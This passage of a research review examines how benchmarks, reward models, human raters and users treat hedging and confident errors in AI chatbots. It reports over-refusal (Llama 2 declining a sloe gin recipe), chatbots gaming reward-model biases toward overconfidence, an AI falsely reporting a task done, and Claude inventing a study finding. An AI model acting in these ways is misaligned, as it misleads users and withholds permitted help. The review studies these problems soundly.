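Artificial Analysis also publishes a "near-pass" rate that allows one or two missed criteria but no material hallucinations. A memo can still get credit if it omits the date, but not if it invents it. This is closer to the incentive Kalai and colleagues want.

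The check also covers only claims about the case documents, not citations of statutes or earlier court decisions, so it wouldn't catch the kind of invented precedent that led to the fines in the Avianca case. Harvey LAB-AA isn't part of the Intelligence Index, so a developer's score on the index doesn't fall if its model invents facts in these documents.

### How far error penalties had spread by late 2026

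Artificial Analysis provides the clearest example of a major ranking that adopted error penalties in 2026, but it applies them unevenly across its indices for particular professions. According to its Japanese-language methods guide, *能力指数の方法論*, non-hallucination counts for 10% of the legal and medical indices and 5% of the finance index. The engineering and economics indices each give 35% to knowledge of the field and nothing to non-hallucination, even though an invented load limit for a bridge could do at least as much harm as an invented statute.

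The company's Decision Index, which tests models on tasks such as sorting documents and choosing the right tool, includes the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam "with an option to decline", according to Artificial Analysis. Such an option discourages guessing only if declining scores better than a wrong answer.

Other 2026 revisions kept the incentive to guess. HLE-Diamond replaced faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has harder tasks and better checks. But as Artificial Analysis runs them, neither gives more credit for admitting ignorance than for failing.

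Open rubrics, which show models how their answers will be scored, would be a further step. AA-Omniscience's instructions state that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much worse an error is. Harvey LAB-AA's instructions don't mention the hallucination penalty, and they tell the model to make reasonable assumptions when necessary and record them.

Models taking AA-Omniscience are supposed to answer only if they are confident, but the prompt doesn't define a confidence threshold. This matters because the same answers count towards several scores with different thresholds. A model that is 30% sure of an answer should give it to improve its accuracy but abstain to improve its net score. At 55%, Carbon should answer to improve its net score but abstain to improve its Intelligence Index score. The developer therefore has to choose a threshold during training.

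## Whether the people and programs that rate answers mark down doubt

Developers train models partly on ratings from people and programs that often can't check the answers. If raters mark down answers simply for saying "I'm not certain", training will discourage a model from saying it even when it's true.

Hedged answers are probably wrong more often, so raters who usually choose confident answers may be choosing correct ones rather than marking down doubt. A fair test keeps the answer the same and changes only the wording, for example by comparing "The answer is 30 September" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 30 September."

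Raters can be right to prefer an answer without a hedge. OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one. The preference does harm when raters score a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one, or above the same wrong answer with a hedge.

### Early evidence from human raters

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of doubt in four public datasets, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, that pair a chosen text with a rejected one. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so a text that expressed doubt was chosen about 47% of the time.

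Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Raters seem to have liked plain statements best.

The difference is small, and the comparison didn't control for correctness, so texts that expressed doubt might have lost because they were worse in other ways.

Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training. The versions without reinforcement learning from human feedback hedged more often than they used emphatic language, while the version with it did the reverse. This result is consistent with a bias against doubt, but it doesn't show which feature of the ratings caused the change.

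In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo studied how tone affects raters' ability to spot errors. They told several models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers scored the responses for quality, and another marked errors. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error more carefully themselves.

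The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive responses. They also reported more errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

This suggests that careful checking reduces the advantage of an assertive tone. But the researchers were not neutral about their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their annotations may be biased. They recommend trained raters with an incentive to be accurate.

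Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or good responses sounded more assertive. The link also varied by model. Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than Meta's Llama 2 13B at the same quality score, so raters can give high scores to a relatively modest model.

### How reward models score stated confidence

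Researchers can more easily hold the answer constant with a reward model, which can score the same text twice. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set that labels one response in each pair as better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each response, choosing high numbers at random from 7 to 10 and low numbers from 0 to 3. They used a prompt to explain that the number expressed confidence in the response's accuracy or helpfulness.

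They made three comparisons:

- the better response with high confidence and the same response with low confidence
- the worse response with high confidence and the same response with low confidence
- the better response with low confidence and the worse response with high confidence

A good reward model would favour high confidence in the first comparison and low confidence in the second. The tested models consistently favoured high confidence in both. In the third, they picked the worse response much more often than without the confidence lines.

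Every reward model in the study had this bias, some more strongly than others. It was weaker without the prompt that explained the numbers. Few training datasets contain such confidence lines, so the models probably didn't learn the preference from people's ratings of those lines. They may have extended a preference for confident wording to numbers.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on responses with random confidence lines, teaching it to favour high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the chatbot is being trained:

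adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (c − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence line, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1.0. An answer with r = 1.5 and 90% confidence gets a final reward of 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.9. An answer with r = 0.5 gets 0.1 with 90% confidence, but 0.8 with 20%. Stating higher confidence therefore raises the final reward only when the answer is better than average.

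With PPO-M, Llama3-8B's expected calibration error on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 6.44 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. A version trained on the same prompts with the original reward model was less well calibrated than the PPO-M version. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias affects how confident a chatbot claims to be.

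Neither correction checks answers against known correct ones. PPO-C treats an answer as good if the reward model scores it above average, so a convincing but false birthday could still earn a bonus for high confidence.

### Hedged right answers against confident wrong ones

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary verbal hedging by giving five reward models plain and hedged answers to questions from four multiple-choice datasets, covering mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning. The plain answers took the form "The answer is …", and the hedged ones began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …"

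The table shows how often each reward model scored a right answer above a plain wrong one. The figures are averages across the four datasets, calculated from the published results.

| Reward model | Plain right answer | Hedged right answer | Hedged right answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 74% |
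| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 72% |

Hedging lowered the success rate of right answers by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Three of the five models scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one more than half the time. One of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, topped the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time.

DeBERTa, the oldest model, had a smaller penalty than the newer ones, but it performed no better than chance to begin with. Zhou and colleagues had found that it gave hedged replies an average score of −1.86 and plain ones 4.03.

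The reward models also scored confident answers higher when the answers were wrong. Given a confident and a hedged version of the same wrong answer to a mathematics problem, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged one higher only 0.7% of the time.

These results aren't directly comparable to the 47% win rate in the human data, though they look far more extreme. The texts in the human data also differed in many other ways that could decide the winner. When only the hedge differs, even a small penalty can decide almost every comparison. The 22.6-point drop is more informative because the penalty had to outweigh the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

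The reward model AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. It scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version 63% of the time. For right answers, it scored the plain version higher 85% of the time on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but scored the hedged version higher 76% of the time where it had ranked them incorrectly. A reward model can therefore score hedged answers higher mainly when it is likely to be mistaken, although this one didn't do so on the other three datasets.

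Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. A reward model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, h, which its final step converts into a score. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain answers, and took the difference as the direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed the part of h that lies along that direction:

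corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The correction almost eliminated the penalty for hedged right answers, while average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still usually preferred the plain version of a right answer on questions they had ranked correctly, but they usually preferred the hedged version on questions they had ranked incorrectly.

However, removing all information about confidence can do harm. In a separate test with labels of low, medium and high confidence, the full correction raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and whether it had picked the right answer, from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the full correction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a correction half as strong left it unchanged.

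### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers usually have several biases to correct. Many reward models favour long answers, for example, so a developer may subtract points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that this penalty can make a chatbot more overconfident.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in the response. They ran each version four times.

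| Measure | No length penalty | 8-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Right answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose while it got fewer trivia questions right. Its stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these problems.

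If the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds ten tokens to an answer, removing it raises the score by 0.8 points under the larger length penalty. The reward model already scores the answer higher without the hedge, so the chatbot gains in two ways by dropping it. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", because training shifts from exploiting one bias to exploiting another.

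In the runs without a length penalty, the chatbot's stated confidence stayed about where it had been before training, even though Skywork-Llama-8B heavily penalises hedging. A biased reward model therefore doesn't always make a chatbot more confident. The runs lasted only 600 steps and started from a chatbot that could already follow instructions, so longer training, or training that began at an earlier stage, might have had more effect.

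The researchers also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't reliably show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. To find out, developers have to train a chatbot with the corrected reward model and examine what it writes. This limit also applies to the hedging correction, which Fein and colleagues tested only on existing answers. A chatbot trained with it might hedge more appropriately, or it might sound sure in some other way.

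### Papers that assume the bias

Some papers on overconfidence treat raters' bias against doubt as established without measuring it. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, writes that human raters "penalize responses that admit uncertainty or say 'I don't know'" and builds a philosophical argument on this claim. The paper has no rating experiment, so it isn't additional evidence for the bias.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, gave Qwen3-8B a point for agreeing with a wrong answer, took away a point for contradicting it, and added up to half a point for confident wording. Sahoo chose these rewards in advance, so the experiment tests their effect on the model, not whether raters would reward answers this way.

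The effect was also small, and calibration didn't collapse, despite the paper's title. Expected calibration error rose from 9.7 to 10.3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Language models as judges

Developers also ask general-purpose language models to judge answers. A reward model's preferences come from its training data, but a judge also gets written instructions, which can determine how it treats doubt. The judge in AbstentionBench must count "I am not sure" as an abstention, and under WildBench's scoring guide, a partly invented answer can score higher than an unhelpful one. When a judge follows such rules, its ratings reflect the choices of whoever wrote them.

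Judges might still mark down doubt when their instructions don't mention it. Leng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from testing their corrected chatbots on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. On MT-Bench's 10-point scale, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after ordinary training, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, it scored 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7, respectively.

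The judges therefore didn't penalise the better-calibrated chatbots much. But these benchmarks don't require chatbots to state a confidence level, so the chatbots may have expressed little doubt for the judges to react to. A more direct test is to give a judge the same answer with and without a hedge, as Fein and colleagues did with reward models.

### Arena votes and the reasons for refusing

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Visitors choose their own prompts, so some will know the answer or be able to check it, but others will judge by tone and apparent completeness.

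A model's Arena rank doesn't show how voters treat admissions of ignorance, because it combines votes on every kind of prompt. A cautious model could lose votes for hedging and make them up by writing better code. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that Arena's scores don't show how features such as confidence differ between models.

Refusals are a particular problem because votes don't distinguish ethical refusals from admissions of ignorance. If a model refuses a harmless request as dangerous and loses the vote, we can't tell from the loss whether the voter would have accepted an honest "I don't know".

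When crowdworkers rated responses for Hosking and colleagues, refusing a reasonable request lowered a response's quality score more than any other type of error, including factual mistakes. But the category covered refusals for any reason, so this is not strong evidence that raters punish abstaining out of doubt.

In one example, two models were asked how to make sloe gin. Llama 2 warned that it might be illegal or harmful and gave no recipe. Command 52B, which had been told to sound unsure, replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin, described how ordinary gin is made and suggested asking a friend. Someone who wanted a recipe might have rejected both replies, but they would at least have learned from Command's why they needed to look elsewhere.

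## How stated uncertainty changes what users believe and do

A rater who picks the more confident of two answers doesn't have to act on either. A user might check a hedged answer, follow it anyway or take the question elsewhere. Experiments on how users respond to a chatbot's doubt measure up to five outcomes:

- trust, meaning how accurate, competent or honest the user thinks the chatbot is
- agreement, meaning whether the user adopts its answer
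- the user's own accuracy, meaning whether the user ends up with the right answer
- satisfaction with the response
- willingness to use the chatbot again

Stated uncertainty can make users less likely to agree with a chatbot but more accurate in what they believe. Suppose a traveller asks whether she needs a visa, and a chatbot replies, "I'm not sure, but I don't think so." The hedge prompts her to check the embassy's website, where she finds that she does need one. She might be grateful for the warning, or she might go straight to the embassy's website next time.

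Only satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again bear directly on demand. Most experiments measure the other three.

### How closely users follow the wording

Users pay attention to expressions of doubt. Zhou and colleagues measured how the phrase introducing an answer to a trivia question affected how often people would rely on it. The table shows some of the results.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
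|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then be four people. The difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be chance, although the weakest phrases hedge twice, with both "not sure" and "maybe".

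The same phrase can have a different effect in another language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with 30 in English and 30 in their other language. They saw only the start of the AI's reply, for example "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

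Participants relied on confidently worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so these phrases may convey less doubt. If a chatbot hedged every answer, its hedges might also come to convey less doubt, though a comparison between languages can't establish that.

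Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk from strongly worded answers by multiplying how often people relied on them by how often they were wrong. For GPT-4o, the result is about 7% in English (66% × 11%) and about 12% in Japanese (79% × 15%). These are rough estimates because the error rates come from a different set of questions.

They also note that people rely even more on plain statements than on emphatic ones, which matches the rating data, where plain statements did best. A developer who wants users to accept its chatbot's answers therefore only needs to leave out expressions of doubt, without adding phrases like "I'm certain".

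### What users can tell from an explanation

Chatbots usually explain their answers, which could help users spot the wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 301 people. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

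The researchers measured how likely a randomly chosen right answer was to have a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. This gap suggests that much of the models' information about their own errors did not reach readers.

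In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and also varied in length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while some responses gave only the answer and the expression of certainty. People were more confident in an answer at each step up in stated certainty, and also when the explanation was longer.

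Long explanations didn't help people judge the answers. People who read them scored 54% on the same measure, and people who saw no explanation scored 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. A long explanation can therefore offset part of a hedge's effect without giving readers more reason to believe the answer.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low confidence. People's confidence tracked accuracy better in these cases. Steyvers thinks developers can train models to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty (UC Irvine, 2025). The experiment supports this idea but didn't test it on a working chatbot, because the researchers selected the matching cases afterwards.

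Knowing that an answer is doubtful also doesn't tell users which answer is right. The participants who got multiple-choice questions had to answer using only their own knowledge and the model's response. They followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### When "I'm not sure, but…" improves accuracy

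Users can benefit more from a hedge if they can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles, and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

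One group saw AI answers without hedges. In a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Participant's answer was right | Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) |
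|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges lowered agreement and confidence and made participants more accurate. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but these could be due to chance. People without the AI were the most accurate and the fastest, so the hedges mostly undid harm the AI caused.

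All three groups with the AI had read a warning that its answers might be wrong even when they sounded convincing. When the AI was wrong, the group with plain answers still got only 33% of the questions right, compared with 65% for people without the AI. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) also observe in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that users often accept wrong answers despite the warnings on every major platform. A general warning may protect a developer in court, as it did in *Walters*, but it appears to help users less than a hedge on a particular answer.

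Kim and colleagues also looked separately at the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. This analysis was exploratory, so its details are less certain than the main results. The table shows how often participants' own answers were right.

| Group and answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, unhedged answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
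| Impersonal group, unhedged answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People who saw first-person hedges also did better when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, scoring 43.6% compared with 33% in the group that saw only plain answers. They seem to have become warier of the AI in general. Impersonal hedges had no such effect on unhedged answers.

Participants' explanations fit this pattern. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. This resembles Gaertig and Simmons's distinction between unsure advisers and uncertain advice.

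The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. An impersonal hedge raised participants' accuracy by 15.2 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 when the AI was right. If x is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, randomly placed hedges help only when

15.2x > 11.7(1 − x)

Hed
ging improves users' accuracy only if more than about 43% of the hedged answers are wrong. In this experiment, 50% were. If a chatbot were wrong only 10% of the time, the same hedges would reduce users' accuracy by about 9 percentage points on the hedged answers. A more accurate model therefore has to be more selective about which answers it hedges.

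### Why hedges need to be on the wrong answers

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much the placement of hedges matters. The study used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes pieces and an AI, GPT-4.1, finds and places them. The person can see the target pattern but not the AI's pieces or board. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one and report that it has done as asked.

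In the study, 210 people viewed recorded exchanges and took the instructor's role. Each time the AI placed a piece, they estimated the chance that the placement was right and said whether they would accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
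|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, participants couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the instructor's request. Adding accurate hedges improved their judgments further, to about the level of participants who could see the board.

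The researchers used the correct answers, which a real chatbot wouldn't have, to decide where to put the accurate hedges. They hedged about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong placements fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%. Acceptance of right placements fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be chance.

For the more realistic version, the researchers asked the AI separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge when the likelihoods were spread widely across the pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the hedged wrong placements and from 87% to 49% for the hedged right ones. Acceptance of wrong placements without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because participants took the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

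If one person had judged each of the 42 hedged placements, the hedges would have led people to accept about five fewer wrong placements (29 × 0.16) and about five fewer right ones (13 × 0.38). Losing a right placement this way is less serious than losing it to an abstention, though, because a participant who didn't accept it could ask the AI to explain it.

The drop from 87% to 49% rests on only 13 placements, and the overall differences between these hedges and the description alone could be due to chance. The AI's uncertainty was also unusually uninformative. In this sample, it was no better than guessing at separating right from wrong placements, whereas the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested scored at least 75% on a similar measure with quiz questions. About 64% of all placements were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have landed on wrong ones about 64% of the time, compared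 with 69% for the AI's hedges.

The experiment therefore shows the effect of hedging almost at random, and a model with better information about its errors should do less damage. But participants responded similarly to poor and good hedges. Both made the AI sound about equally unsure, at 57 and 59 on a 100-point scale, compared with 86 for the description alone. Users who can't check the answer have no obvious way to tell whether a chatbot's doubt is informative.

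### Satisfaction with hedged answers and refusals

User satisfaction is a closer measure of demand than trust or agreement, and the little evidence on it doesn't show that users always prefer confident answers. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), 156 people played Codenames, a game of working out which words on a board a clue refers to. An AI helped them and expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest when it expressed medium uncertainty.

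People were most satisfied with the AI when it expressed medium uncertainty, regardless of how accurate it was. This counts against the simplest version of the view that customers prefer a confident adviser. But if the result holds more widely, a developer could please users by giving its chatbot a mildly tentative tone on every answer, regardless of how likely each answer was to be correct. The tone would then not help users decide which answers to check.

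In Codenames, a clue often fits several words, so "it could be" is a natural thing for a teammate to say. The same phrase might be more annoying from a chatbot asked for a date or a dose.

Refusing to answer tests users' tolerance for uncertainty more than hedging does. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared satisfaction with genuine answers, hallucinations and refusals, and varied how often the AI refused and whether it explained why. Satisfaction with the genuine answers and the hallucinations stayed about the same across these conditions, so refusing some questions didn't seem to make people less satisfied with the answers they got to others.

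That is mildly encouraging for cautious chatbots, but it doesn't settle whether Xing is right that users would leave them. Each abstention replaces an answer, so users' average satisfaction could fall even if they like the remaining answers as much as before. Suppose users rate answers at 4 out of 5 and abstentions at 2. Raising the share of abstentions from 10% to 30% would lower the average from 3.8 to 3.4.

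Explaining a refusal seems to work best when refusals are rare. People who got explanations were more satisfied with refusals when the AI refused less often. Without explanations, the frequency made no difference. People with a greater need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite answers, showed a smaller gap in satisfaction between genuine answers and hallucinations, so they may mind false answers less.

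Besides having a model hedge or refuse, developers can have it remove doubtful details or make them vaguer. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) found that these changes produced more trust than highlighting the doubtful details, without making the answers seem worse.

### Whether users would come back

The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to measuring willingness to use a system again. At the end, participants rated four statements, which the researchers combined into a "trust intention" score and interpreted as a desire to use the system. On a five-point scale, the score averaged 3.25 with plain answers, 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal hedges. The first-person score was significantly lower than both others.

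This is weaker support for Xing than it first appears, even for first-person hedges, because none of the four statements covers whether the participant would use the system again. They cover depending on it for an important question, always relying on it to find information, feeling comfortable acting on its answers and using them without hesitation. One participant who saw first-person hedges called the AI "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it, but someone could disagree with all four statements and still use the chatbot again because it is quick and free.

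A low score was also reasonable here, since the AI was wrong half the time. People who had become warier of it were judging it more accurately, and a developer could have raised the score by hiding the problem. The hedges didn't damage the AI's general reputation either. Participants' ratings of its competence, honesty and good intentions averaged 3.90 with plain answers, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones, and these differences could easily be chance.

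Participants' reported behavior may be more informative. In the first-person group, they reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They said they used the AI's answer 57% of the time when it was hedged and 73% when it wasn't. Hedges therefore lead some users to check another source, and users who find a good answer there may start there next time.

Still, the first-person group searched the internet on only 27% of all its questions, compared with 93% for people without the AI. Even though the AI expressed uncertainty in half of its answers, it replaced most of the searching that people would otherwise have done.

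These experiments don't show how many customers a developer would lose or gain by making its chatbot hedge. They do suggest that the number would depend on the wording, since impersonal hedges did not measurably reduce trust intention and a medium level of doubt increased satisfaction. But participants answered questions set by researchers in a single session, usually for a fixed payment, and had no subscription to cancel or rival chatbot to switch to.

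### What a study of demand would have to measure

A study of continued use would need to follow people for weeks or months as they asked their own questions. It should record how often they came back, which kinds of question they stopped asking and whether they took those questions to a rival assistant. It would also have to vary the stated uncertainty while keeping the underlying answers the same.

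An experiment with three versions of one chatbot could separate the main explanations. The first version would answer plainly, the second would hedge when the model's internal confidence was low, and the third would hedge as often as the second but at random. If users left both hedging versions at the same rate, they would be reacting to the tone. If they stayed longer with the second than the third, they would be responding to the information in the hedges. Further versions could compare first-person hedges with impersonal ones.

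Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 60% of users of the plain version were still active after three months, and hedging reduced this to 57%. That drop would matter to a company with a hundred million users. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, though, researchers would need about 4,200 people in each group, compared with about 100 in the study by Kim and colleagues.

A test of willingness to pay should involve a real purchase. Researchers could let participants try two versions of an AI assistant and then ask for the most they would pay for another month of each. A computer would pick one version and a random price. Participants who had named at least that price for that version would buy a month of it at the random price, and the others would buy nothing. The amount participants name affects whether they buy but not what they pay, so they have no reason to exaggerate or understate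 it.

If a participant named a price of $12 a month for the plain version of a chatbot and $9 for the version that hedges, the hedges would have reduced its value to that person by $3 a month. A company that pays for its chatbot's mistakes might name a higher price for the hedging version. Both would need to use the chatbot long enough to find some of its errors before naming a price.

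## Whether users notice and punish confident errors

When people decide how much they would pay for a chatbot, they can only account for the errors they have noticed. The view that buyers pay for reliability is therefore right only if users discover that a confident answer was wrong and then hold it against the chatbot. There is good experimental evidence that people hold such errors against a chatbot once they discover them, but much less evidence that they discover them.

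### How trust changes when users learn of errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to track trust over time. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence level that supposedly came from an AI. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the truth. The researchers made up the questions, so nobody could look up the answers. Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time and expressed more confidence when it was right.

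One group saw only normal answers. A second group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones given with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. The second group bet about 5 cents a question after the errors, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. A third group saw five right answers given with no more than 40% confidence instead of the five errors. Its bets also fell, but by less.

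Repeated confident errors had a lasting effect on trust. In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, one error had no clear effect, but participants who saw five were still betting 5.3 cents in the last 20 questions, compared with 6.8 for those who saw none. By then, they had relearned when to believe the AI, judging its answers almost as well as the others (90% correct against 92%), but they were still reluctant to bet. Confident errors on mathematics questions also lowered bets on trivia, and vice versa, though bets fell more on the topic with the errors.

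The bets are an imperfect measure of trust. Participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a low bet shows only that they felt unsure whether to believe it. More importantly, the game revealed the truth after every answer, unlike ordinary use.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, compared the effects of a model's record and its stated confidence. They asked 1,224 people to predict, with help from a machine-learning model, whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After 20 predictions, people learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them. They then made 20 more predictions. Everyone saw the same advice from the model, but with different levels of confidence.

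People who had seen the better record said they trusted the model more, and they switched to its prediction more often when they disagreed with it. Both effects were about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of experiment. High confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but it didn't make them follow the model more often or say they trusted it more.

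In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) summarise the research as finding that performance matters most to trust, but that accurate confidence leads to higher trust when performance drops.

These results favour the reliability view, since a good record mattered more than a confident manner. But Rechkemmer and Yin calculated the record and displayed it next to each prediction. Chatbots don't display how often they have been wrong, so users have to find the errors themselves.

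### How often users find errors

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise his 2018 study of poetry workshops about environmental change. Claude reported that poetry improved memory by 27%, but the study hadn't measured memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth caught the error because he had written the paper, and he writes that he could not have spotted it from the summary alone if the paper had been someone else's.

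Many users may underestimate how often they receive false answers. One in nine Britons who use AI daily to find facts say they have never encountered a hallucination, according to YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*. If someone asks one factual question a day and 1% of the answers contain a false statement, the chance of getting through a year without receiving one is about 3% (0.99^365). Some of those who answered "never" have probably received false statements and believed them.

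Among people who use AI for facts, 21% of those who often encounter hallucinations rate their trust in chatbots at 6 or more out of 10, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never encounter them. This is consistent with users punishing errors, but people who already distrust chatbots may also check more answers and so find more mistakes.

Most people don't routinely check AI answers. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 70.1% said they checked only sometimes, rarely or never, although 89.5% accepted at least part of the responsibility for checking. People who feel responsible for checking may also overstate how often they do it.

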